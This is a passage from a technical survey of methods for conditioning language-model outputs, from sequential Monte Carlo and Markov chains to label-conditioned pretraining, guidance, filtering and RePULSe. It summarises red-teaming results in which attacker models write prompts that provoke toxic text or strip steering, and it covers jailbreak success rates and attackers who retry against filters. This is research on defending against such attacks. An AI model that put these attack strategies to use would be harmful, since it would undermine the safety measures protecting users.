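3. Resample K partial texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts are likely to have several copies and others disappear.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to enforce constraints on language models. In one example, the model has to continue "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. Masking allows the token "mortg" because the word is not yet too long, but the model then has no natural way to continue.

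If we sample tokens with masking, the weight at each step should be the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. This weight is tiny after "mortg", because the model gives most of the probability to "age", which the constraint forbids. Resampling will then probably replace that partial text with a copy of one that has a higher weight. The product of these weights over a whole text is the same factor k₁ · … · kₙ that describes how masking distorts the distribution.

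Lew and colleagues say their method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also extends several partial texts but looks for the most probable completion. That completion can be very untypical. With a wide beam, LLaMA-7B completes "The Fed says" with just "no". This has a probability of only about 8 in a million, but any particular long completion is even less probable, because the probability of long completions is spread over a huge number of variants.

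Masking weights reveal a problem only once the text has already run into it. Twisted SMC looks further ahead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train twist functions ψ(h) that estimate c(h), the chance that a text beginning with h will meet the criterion. After adding the token v to h, a partial text gets the weight

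[a(v | h) / q(v | h)] · ψ(hv) / ψ(h),

with b(x) in place of ψ once the text is finished. When these weights are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate twists cancel and leave a(x) b(x) / q(x), apart from a constant. Bad twists therefore increase the number of particles needed, but do not change the distribution that the method approaches. In FUDGE, by contrast, errors in the classifier's predictions directly distort the output.

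Good twists can also improve the proposal. In the two-token example, the exact twists are 0.01 for "a" and 0.99 for "b". Choosing the first token in proportion to a(v)·ψ(v) gives "a" 8.3% of the time, so a single particle is enough. With rough twists of 0.05 and 0.95, the proposal would choose "a" 32% of the time, and the weights would correct the difference.

Zhao and colleagues report that sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) with learned twists can closely approximate the target distribution even if the reference model proposes the tokens, though this may take many particles. They tested the method on generating reviews with a required sentiment, filling gaps in texts and finding undesirable outputs.

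SMC also gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any choice of twists and any number of particles. The average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues also obtain an upper bound using an exact sample from the target, which rejection sampling can provide if Z is not too small. The sum of the forward and reverse KL between the sampler and the target is at most the gap between the two bounds. Developers can use these bounds to check whether a sampler has lost part of the target, which an acceptance rate cannot show.

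Lipkin and colleagues point out that learning twists requires compute-intensive fine-tuning. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses programmed checks instead. According to Lipkin and colleagues, this approach needs constraints that developers can split into fast and slow parts, and it still has to evaluate the fast part for large sets of tokens.

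### Avoiding a check of the whole vocabulary

Masking can be slow because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Parsers have shortcuts for grammars, but if the check is an arbitrary program, masking has to run it on every token at every step.

Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), which draws a token from the model and checks only that token. If the token fails, AWRS removes it from the vocabulary for this step and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

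SMC also needs the total probability k of the allowed tokens, which AWRS has not computed. An unbiased estimate is enough, and AWRS gets one by continuing to draw until a second token passes. Let s be the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n the number that failed in both rounds together. The estimate is

k̂ = (1 − s) / (n + 1).

In the two-token example, k is 0.01 after a first "a", because the model wants to write "b" 99% of the time. There are three possible outcomes:

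| Draws | Probability | Estimate of k |
|---|---|---|
| "a" passes, "a" passes | 0.0001 | 1 |
| "a" passes, "b" fails, "a" passes | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| "b" fails, "a" passes, "a" passes | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The average estimate is 0.0001 + 0.00495 + 0.00495 = 0.01, as required.

AWRS is slow only if there are many forbidden tokens whose individual probabilities are comparable to or larger than k, the total probability of the allowed tokens. The chance of drawing a forbidden token of probability u before the first allowed token is u / (u + k), so improbable forbidden tokens are rarely drawn unless k is also tiny. AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step. In a pattern-matching task, adaptive rejection without the weights took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for masking, with about the same accuracy.

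Lipkin and colleagues compared several methods on five tasks with eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, and the table gives each method's accuracy in percent. "Filtering" generates ten complete texts and discards those that fail. "SMC with checks" draws tokens from the model and drops partial texts that violate the constraint.

| Task | No constraint | Adaptive rejection, no weights | Filtering, 10 texts | SMC with checks, 10 particles | SMC with AWRS, 5 particles |
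|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| JSON | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| Drug-like molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

The weights helped most in goal inference, where they raised accuracy from 18.0% to 52.8%. They made no real difference for molecules and patterns. In those tasks, the check allows a token only if a valid completion exists, so there are fewer dead ends to correct.

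The comparison between the two forms of SMC is less clear. AWRS had the higher average on all five tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all except pattern matching. It used half as many particles but was still slower on three tasks. Lipkin and colleagues varied the number of particles and report that AWRS then reached higher accuracy in less time on every task. The scores measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show how close either sampler came to the conditioned distribution.

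### Markov chains

A Markov chain sampler starts with a complete text and repeatedly proposes a change, which it accepts or rejects. The Metropolis–Hastings rule chooses the acceptance probability so that if the current text has the target distribution, the next one does too. If the changes can eventually reach every text that has nonzero probability under the target, the distribution of the chain's current text approaches the target from any starting text.

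Several groups used such chains before current chat models existed. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) mentions samplers from 2018 and 2020 that changed one token at a time. Others used masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, or adapted physics methods designed for continuous quantities.

Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, targets the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / M, without training the language model. Each step picks a random position in the current text x, lets the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new text y with probability

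min(1, exp((r(y) − r(x)) / β) · |x| / |y|),

where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the texts. If the reward falls by 1, β is 1 and the lengths are equal, the chain accepts the change 37% of the time.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the rule. A text twice as probable under the reference model should appear twice as often, and the model already proposes it twice as often. QAlign therefore needs only a model that can continue a given beginning and a reward for finished texts, so it can work through an API that does not return probabilities.

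The same rule can condition on a yes-or-no criterion. The chain starts from a text that passes, rejects every rewrite that fails, and accepts the others with probability min(1, |x|/|y|). Every text in the chain therefore passes, but the texts follow the conditional distribution only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

Successive texts share a beginning, so the chain explores slowly. QAlign generates many texts and returns the most common answer, or for open-ended tasks, the text most similar to the others. Its benchmark results therefore measure the quality of these selected outputs, not of random draws from the target distribution.

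The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate up to 4,096 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model trained for such problems. QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased. Best-of-n, which returns the text with the highest reward out of n, was better at first, but its error rate later began to rise. On altered versions of the problems, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign only matched a simple majority vote, and needed a lot of computation to do so.

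Faria and Smith attribute the difference to the target distribution. More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, while a larger n changes best-of-n's target. Under strong assumptions, including roughly normal rewards, they show that best-of-n resembles an exponential tilt whose β shrinks as n grows. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.62 for 16 texts and 0.32 for 1,024. As n grows, best-of-n therefore relies more on the reward model's highest scores, including mistaken ones.

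In the second experiment, the methods used a general reward model and 1,024 texts per question from Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.1% for QAlign, 62.3% for a majority vote, 59.2% for a vote weighted by reward and 53.5% for best-of-n. A version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO reached 65.6% with a majority vote. QAlign beat this version on only two of the five benchmarks, and most of its lead in average accuracy came from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions.

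Correcting an already good proposal with a Markov chain takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues also tested a chain that draws an entirely new text from the proposal at each step. Halving the divergence took ten times the computation of ordinary rejection, and reducing it to a tenth took 50 times. Quasi-rejection sampling needed far less computation in both cases.

### Exactness and cost

The table compares the methods for a yes-or-no criterion.

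| Method | What is exact | What it only approaches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection from the reference model | The whole distribution | Nothing | 1/Z draws per text, 435 for "amazing" |
| GUARD | Every text passes | The proportions, as the proposal improves | 1/Z_q draws, 2.4 for "amazing", plus training |
| Quasi-rejection | Every text passes | The proportions, as C grows | 1.36 times GUARD's draws to halve the error in one test |
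| Twisted SMC | The estimate of Z is unbiased | The distribution, as particles are added | K texts per run, plus any training of twists |
| SMC with AWRS | Each token has the masked distribution, and the weights are unbiased | The distribution, as particles are added | K texts per run, usually two or three checks per token |
| QAlign's chain, started from a passing text | Every text passes | The proportions, as steps are added | One partial rewrite per step, with many steps between nearly independent texts |

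SMC can return nothing if none of its particles ends in a valid text, whereas rejection sampling can keep drawing samples. Drawing more samples from GUARD does not bring its distribution closer to the target, because the error comes from the proposal.

The best method depends partly on how often the developer will reuse a criterion. Training GUARD for "amazing" took 800,000 draws and then saved about 433 draws per accepted text, so it breaks even after about 1,850 texts, or somewhat later if one counts the compute used for training updates. For a criterion that applies to a single request, such as a particular database's schema, SMC with AWRS needs no training, but it does need a check that works on unfinished texts. If the developer can only score finished texts and the reference model rarely passes, the remaining options are training a proposal or running a long chain.

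## Conditioning on labels and instructions

All the methods so far start from a finished reference model. A developer who controls the training data can instead use a classifier or a program to put a label in front of every training text, such as "good" if the text meets the criterion and "bad" if it doesn't. The model learns to predict the texts that follow each label, so the developer can get a text that meets the criterion by giving the model the label "good" and letting it continue. This takes one draw however rare such texts are, because training has already separated them from the rest.

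### When a label amounts to conditioning

Let D(x) be the share of the text x in the training data, and suppose that the label "good" stands before exactly those texts with b(x) = 1. By Bayes' rule, a model that learns the labelled data perfectly has the distribution

π(x | good) = D(x) · P(good | x) / P(good) = D(x) b(x) / Z,

where Z is the share of good texts in the data. A model that learned the same data perfectly without labels would have a(x) = D(x), and conditioning it on b would give the same formula. The two approaches therefore have the same target, and any difference between them comes from imperfect learning.

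Wrong labels change the target distribution. Suppose 7.4% of the training biographies are about women, and the labelling program labels 95% of these but also 2% of the others. Then 8.9% of the texts carry the label, and only 79% of those are about women. Rejection sampling with the same program would give the same 79%. But a developer who finds the error can fix a rejection sampler immediately, whereas a model trained on the labels needs new labels and retraining.

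Rare labels give the model few examples to learn from. If 8 in 100,000 texts contain the word "Wikileaks", a million training texts include about 80 examples. A model trained with this label may imitate those examples too closely or largely ignore the label. Rejection sampling from an unlabelled model is much slower, but it returns the word in all the contexts where that model would use it.

The equality also fails if the label is a score and the developer asks for a higher score than any in the training data. Z is then zero, so Bayes' rule leaves the conditional distribution undefined. Rejection sampling from the training data would reveal the problem by never returning a text. A labelled model still generates text, but the result depends on how the network extrapolates from lower scores.

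### Labels from the start of training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as names and card numbers, and to write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. A classifier or a program scored every sentence or line of code, and conditional training put one of two label tokens before it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. Labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

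The study compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other objectives.

| Objective | Treatment of undesirable text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it "bad" | Best overall trade-off between good scores and capabilities |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of capabilities on two tasks |
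| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement for toxicity, small for the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slight improvement, clear loss of capabilities |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below a predicted value | Much the same |

The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. A model that had learned the conditional distribution exactly would have kept every sentence below 0.00056, the threshold for a "good" sentence. The 0.0011 average suggests that the conditionally trained model did not, although the classifier scored whole samples here rather than individual sentences. One possible reason is that the researchers blocked both label tokens during generation, so only the beginning of each sample carried a label.

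Filtering is also a form of conditioning, because a model trained only on documents that pass the filter learns the distribution of those documents. It therefore scored well, and on code style it scored better than conditional training. But filtering discards text that a labelled model would learn from. The main measure of capabilities was the forward KL between GPT-3, a much larger model, and the trained model. By that measure, filtering did the most damage on personal information and code. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language understanding. It did worse than ordinary training on programming problems, where filtering equalled or beat conditional training.

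Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's weight in training by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's reward, so its target distribution is the training data tilted exponentially by reward. For toxicity, the researchers set β to 1. The most toxic sentence then keeps 37% of the weight of a harmless one, so the tilt is too weak to have removed most of the toxicity.

To compare early with late labels, Korbak and colleagues also switched ordinary models to conditional training after 50% or 90% of their training. On personal information, the final scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% that the paper cites as typical for fine-tuning. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results were not competitive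 with supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore doesn't compare conditional training with a well-tuned version of the method behind most chat assistants.

The advantage persisted under attack. For ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke undesirable text, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. On personal information, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a model trained with labels only late in training had after one. Unlikelihood training resisted these attacks best on toxicity, by a wide margin, but worst on personal information. No method was safe, since every method's score was still rising after the tenth round.

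In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest a "fresh start hypothesis", which holds that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. They concede that they lack strong evidence for it. In their experiment, the models that received labels earlier also received more of them, so either the timing or the amount could explain the results.

The post also compares conditional training to quantilizers. Like a quantilizer, conditioning on a "good" label limits how much more probable any text can become, and it doesn't push the model towards texts that score far above the threshold. The model should therefore exploit the classifier's errors less than one that maximises the score.

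### What later studies confirm and change

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a similar idea on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning token across 5% of the positions in harmful passages. During generation, their search method discards the half of the candidates most likely to produce the warning token next. The model therefore predicts the label instead of receiving it as input, and it classifies unfinished texts itself, whereas FUDGE uses a separate classifier for this.

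After safety training, all their models resisted nearly all attacks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and attacked them again. About 8% of attacks succeeded on the model that had seen warning tokens in pretraining, compared with about 30% on a model that had seen them only in fine-tuning. The 8% figure matches the result for their complete method, which also changes the training data in other ways, so the tokens may not account for the whole difference.

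In experiments by Maini and colleagues, filtering did worse than in the 2023 study. Training only on the safest texts raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful texts rewritten with explanations lowered it to 33.6%, examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and material on why the content is harmful lowered it to 20.0%. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The filtering method may also matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), refusal training generalised poorly after whole documents on a topic were removed, but after individual tokens were removed, it generalised at least as well as in an unfiltered model.

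In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied when a model was trained on labeled comments while keeping the amount fixed. They inserted short first-person comments, written by a language model following a list of values, into about 10% of the training documents. A special marker precedes each comment and later also precedes the assistant's replies, so it labels who is writing rather than how good the text is. They trained one version of the model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage.

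The early version made risky choices less often than the late one in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training data. The late version resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, at least as well as the early one. These results support the fresh start hypothesis for values but not for resistance to jailbreaks. Early labels may have done better under attack in the 2023 study because there were more of them. The benefits shrank when the later chat training did not match the style of the comments.

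*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the training data. It describes this early intervention as complementary to later training and reports only a marginal effect on capabilities.

### Keeping the label apart from the text

Two labels cannot describe most of what a developer might want to control. SteerLM (2023) fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with levels of several attributes, such as helpfulness, so that users can request a combination of levels. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model using 844 labels. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles.

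They explain the value of a label by comparing it with a model that has none. Such a model has to infer the kind of text f from the beginning h:

p(v | h) = Σ P(f | h) · p(v | h, f),

where v is the next token and the sum runs over all kinds f. Whoever writes h controls P(f | h), so a few sentences in the style of the website Reddit can make the model continue in that style. If the label supplies f, this inference drops out of the prediction.

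A label in the same stream as the text could still lose its influence as the text grows. Castillo and colleagues therefore put the labels through a separate part of the network, which the text-generating part can read but not change. They also spliced training documents together, so that the preceding text poorly predicted what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. During generation, the model itself predicts the labels of the next passage, and the developer shifts the predicted labels in the desired direction.

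They tested this by steering models towards a concept while an attacker tried to remove the concept by adding text to the request. The attacker was a language model that improved its attacks over several attempts.

| Method | Share of the concept score left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Separate labels, 3B model | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow an instruction about the concept | 85% |
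| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on a list of labels as in SteerLM | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, instruction in the prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19% |

The two Pythia models show that fine-tuning alone provides much of the robustness against this attacker. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning did more damage to the Pythia model with instructions, which kept 69% of its concept score, but less to the one with lists, which kept 82%. It removed 2 of 37 concepts from the model with separate labels, 21 of 47 from the Pythia model with instructions and 11 of 33 from the one with lists. But without an attack, the Pythia model with instructions expressed the concepts more strongly than the model with separate labels.

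Labelling takes a lot of computation. It took only 5–10% of the total here because the researchers repeated a small dataset almost ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining. The model answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% for a comparable Pythia model and 57% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose training data was more than 20 times larger. An attacker who can write directly into the network's internal layers can still remove most of the steering.

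### Quark: asking for the best and relabelling

Labels can only request what the training data contains. Quark, a fine-tuning method by Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, gets around this by generating new data at each stage. After filling a pool with scored texts from the reference model, it repeats three steps:

1. Sort the pool by score and divide it into equal groups, usually five, each with its own label.
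2. Train the model to predict the texts in each group from their label, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the reference model.
3. Ask the model for texts with the top label, score them and add them to the pool.

In Quark's first round, the top label means the best 20% of the reference model's texts, so a model that learned it exactly would diverge from the reference by ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If each later pool held only new texts, the top label would mean the best fifth of that fifth, or 4% of the original distribution, in the second round and 0.8% in the third. Quark moves more slowly because it keeps the old texts and penalises divergence. The meaning of the top label still changes from round to round, so Quark, unlike the distributional policy gradient, has no fixed target distribution. The advantage is that Quark never conditions on a score far beyond those of its examples.

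Lu and colleagues applied Quark to GPT-2 Large, with a commercial toxicity classifier as the reward. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts that can lead to toxic text. They compared Quark with PPO, which included a KL penalty, and with DExperts, which steers generation using two additional models.

| | GPT-2 | DExperts | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 52.0% | 12.8% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
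| Average toxicity of the worst continuation | 0.527 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | 11.3 | 32.4 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

Quark also did slightly better than PPO at changing sentiment. After negative prompts, 46.6% of its continuations were positive, compared with 43.1% for PPO and none for GPT-2. It was less effective than unlikelihood training at reducing repetition. Quark cut the share of repeated two-word sequences from 69% to 40%, while unlikelihood training cut it to 24%. The small differences between Quark and PPO depend on how well the researchers tuned PPO, but the results show that ordinary next-token training on labelled samples can compete with reinforcement learning.

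### Guidance: exaggerating the effect of a label

A model that sometimes trains without labels can predict the next token both with and without one. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, combines the two predictions. It gives each token v the score

log π(v | h) + γ · [log π(v | h, y) − log π(v | h)],

where y is the label, and then turns the scores back into probabilities. With γ = 0 the label has no effect, with γ = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the label, and a larger γ exaggerates the difference.

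By Bayes' rule, the ratio π(v | h, y) / π(v | h) equals c(hv)/c(h), the factor used in the exact rule for choosing tokens. This is the chance that the finished text will fit the label after choosing v, divided by the chance before. Guidance raises this ratio to the power γ. For a yes-or-no criterion and a perfect model, γ = 1 is therefore exact conditioning, and a larger value distorts the result. In the example where a model writes two tokens that must match, γ = 1 produces "aa" and "bb" with the correct probabilities of 98.78% and 1.22%. With γ = 2, the probability of "bb" falls to 0.14%, although "bb" meets the criterion just as well as "aa". A larger γ can still be useful when a real model responds too weakly to its labels.

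Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, extend guidance from one label to any reward that depends on labelled properties. Their method, RCFG, is for users who know how they would trade one property against another but not which combination is best. Let r(y) be the reward for the properties y. If v comes next and the model then continues as usual, the average reward is

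Q(v, h) = Σ r(y) · P(y | h) · π(v | h, y) / π(v | h),

where the sum runs over the possible properties. The last factor is again the guidance ratio. An ideal sampler would multiply the probability of each token by Q to the power γ, which is a tilt of the next-token distribution.

RCFG approximates this tilt in three ways. It averages the logarithms of the ratios instead of taking the logarithm of their average, which undervalues tokens that lead to very different outcomes. It draws a few sets of properties from existing data instead of working out which ones are still likely after h. It also standardises the rewards of these sets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standardised rewards sum to zero, so the unlabelled prediction cancels out of the correction, which then raises tokens that are more likely under high-reward properties than under low-reward ones. With γ = 2 and two sets whose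 rewards are +1 and −1, a token with probability 0.3 under the better set and 0.1 under the worse one has its probability tripled before rescaling.

The experiments used molecules written as strings of characters. Peysakhovich and Berman trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens, with up to 25 properties listed before each molecule. The model produced valid molecules more than 99% of the time and matched over 95% of the requested properties. They then defined 24 rewards, such as keeping the molecular weight near 400 while minimising the number of certain chemical groups.

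RCFG achieved gains comparable to many steps of reinforcement learning, without losing diversity or needing training for each reward. When the best combination of properties was known and achievable, requesting it directly worked better on average. But for 4 of the 24 rewards, the direct request did worse than both RCFG and reinforcement learning. These rewards favoured a high value of one property and a low value of another that usually rises with it, so the training data contained few examples of the combination.

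Each set of properties requires another run of the model for every token, so training may be worthwhile when the reward stays the same. Training the model for fifty steps to imitate RCFG also gave reinforcement learning a faster start. It is unclear whether the method works as well for text, since properties such as helpfulness are much harder to label than molecular weight.

### Asking in words

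An instruction such as "write a polite reply" is the easiest way to request a property and the weakest form of conditioning. By Bayes' rule, putting the instruction t before a text x gives

π(x | t) = P(x) · P(t | x) / P(t),

where P(t | x) is the probability that this instruction would come before this text. A text therefore becomes more probable if it is the kind of text that follows such a request, whether or not it has the property. If 80% of the replies to requests for a short answer are short in the training data, a perfect predictor of that data writes short answers 80% of the time. Chat training raises compliance by adding examples in which the reply does what the instruction asks, but the model still learns what follows a request.

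An instruction also makes the output more likely to have other features typical of replies to such instructions. In the GUARD experiments, for example, the prompted texts with "amazing" were less varied than the target distribution. Classifier labels have less of this problem because the classifier assigns them by checking each text rather than the context before it.

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calls natural-language instructions weak, and proposes something between an instruction and a label. The method trains a few special tokens for each safety rule and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A developer can then switch rules on and combine them for different users or regions. The paper reports strong protection against harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals.

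Instructions are even less reliable for properties of the whole distribution, as the failed attempts to set gender shares by prompt showed. But models have some control over how random their outputs are. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, a 2026 study, gave open models a choice between two options with no correct answer and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models raised or lowered their entropy as requested, and more explicit prompts worked better. The study also found a direction in the models' internal activity linked to these instructions. Shifting the activity along this direction changed the entropy even without such an instruction in the prompt.

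This kind of control could help a developer who wants an even split between two options, because 50:50 has the highest possible entropy. It is not enough for other proportions, because a model that picks the first option 30% of the time has the same entropy (0.61 nats) as one that picks it 70% of the time.

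## Making harmful outputs rarer

Most of what a chat model writes is harmless, so ruling out harmful outputs should change its distribution very little. If 1% of outputs are harmful, conditioning on harmlessness moves the distribution only −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats from the original, and a perfect filter rejects one sample in a hundred. But real filters make mistakes, and on some prompts most outputs are harmful.

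### Redrawing and refusing

Suppose 1% of a model's texts are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful texts but also rejects 2% of the harmless ones. Of 10,000 texts, 5 of the 100 harmful ones pass, along with 9,702 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The harmful share falls from 1% to 5/9,707, or about 0.05%. The system has to redraw about 3% of the time, and about two thirds of the rejected texts are harmless.

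If a filter passes 5% of harmful texts and 98% of harmless ones on a given prompt, it multiplies the odds of harm by 0.05/0.98, or about 1/20. Suppose 99% of the model's outputs on that prompt are harmful. Of 10,000 texts, 495 harmful and 98 harmless ones pass, so a system that redraws until a text passes still returns a harmful one 83% of the time. Such prompts may be rare in ordinary use, but attackers search for them.

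The alternative is to refuse after a limited number of rejections. The table shows what happens on the two kinds of prompt.

| Maximum draws | Ordinary prompt: refused | Ordinary prompt: harmful | Dangerous prompt: refused | Dangerous prompt: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.05% | 94% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.05% | 88% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 83% | 14% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.05% | 54% | 38% |
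| No limit | 0 | 0.05% | 0 | 83% |

The second draw removes nearly all the refusals on ordinary prompts, and later draws have almost no further benefit there. But each further draw on the dangerous prompt increases the chance of a harmful output.

A rejection is also evidence that the prompt is dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. After one rejection, the current prompt has only a 3% chance of being dangerous, because the filter occasionally rejects ordinary outputs too. After two rejections the chance is 51%, and after three it is 97%. With these numbers, it makes sense to redraw once and refuse after the second rejection. If attackers send a larger share of the prompts, or if a single harmful text could do great damage, the system should refuse after the first rejection.

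Even immediate refusal does not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful text, 14 attempts have about a 51% chance of producing at least one, so the developer also has to limit repeated requests.

Refusing can be sensible even with a perfect filter. On the dangerous prompt, rejection sampling would need 100 draws on average to find a harmless text. If the model's harmless responses to that prompt are mostly refusals, the result would usually be a refusal that the system could have given immediately.

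*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes safety gating as a common approach. A separate classifier, such as Llama Guard, checks the prompt or the response and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. This is the first row of the table. The paper points out that gating does not determine what the model should write instead.

### Why average reward does little about rare harm

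A filter divides the odds of harm by a fixed factor, so it helps to start with a model that is rarely harmful. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a one-in-a-million failure matters for a system that answers billions of requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to preventing such failures because it learns from texts that the current model samples. If one output in 10,000 is bad, only about 2.5% of batches of 250 contain a bad output, and training on the other batches does not directly make bad outputs less likely.

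In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of a bad output, training on average reward makes slower progress as bad outputs become rarer. When the probability ε of a bad output is small, training lowers the log-odds at a rate proportional to ε, so 1/ε grows at a constant rate. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% raises 1/ε by 900, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% raises 1/ε by 9,000. Each tenfold reduction therefore takes ten times as long as the one before.

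### RePULSe

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad outputs. For a model π and a reward r, this sampler aims at the distribution proportional to

π(x) · exp(−λ·r(x)).

The sampler's target is an exponential tilt of the current model π towards low rewards. It favours texts that are both bad and relatively likely under π, and it changes as π learns. Training minimises the forward KL because the sampler should cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. Conditioning on a reward below a threshold worked less well in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the sampler has nothing to learn from when a batch contains no text below the threshold, whereas the tilt always favours the worst texts available.

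Each training step then has two parts:

1. Draw texts from π and apply ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Draw texts from the sampler, correct their proportions with importance weights, and lower their probability under π.

In the one-parameter model, the second part lowers the log-odds at a rate that barely depends on ε, so each tenfold reduction in ε takes about the same time. This works only if the sampler keeps finding bad outputs as they become rarer.

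For a single prompt, the second loss has the same average effect as lowering the rewards of bad texts even further, so it is not a new objective in itself. RePULSe adds a way to find enough of these texts to learn from.

The choice of loss for the second part also matters. Zhao and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad texts, with their average reward as the baseline. This raised the probability of the less bad texts, and the model soon learned to write bad outputs that were not the worst. Lowering the probability of every sampled text avoided this problem.

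### What the RePULSe experiments found

The first test used DistilGPT2, a small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and outputs of two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. With so few tokens, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. However, without a KL penalty, the trained model mostly produced phrases such as "member member", so this test provides little evidence about whether the method preserves useful text.

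Two further tests used the chat models SmolLM-135M-Instruct, limited to 20 tokens per answer, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, limited to 100. Training used 20,000 prompts, some adversarial, and included a KL penalty. The researchers counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, which they set so that most answers below it were egregiously bad.

The baselines for RePULSe were PPO, RLOO, RLOO with a reward that penalizes bad texts more heavily, and a version of RePULSe that samples from π itself instead of from a trained sampler. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so the other methods got twice as many updates to π.

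On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the share of bad answers. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared where bad answers were rarest. The pattern was similar for the average return of the worst answers, meaning the worst 0.01% for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. The researchers chose these shares so that the rewards were similar to those of the bad answers, which suggests that bad answers were about this common. At 0.01%, the 50,000 test answers from each trained model would contain only about five bad ones, so the tests are too small to show whether one-in-a-million failures became rarer.

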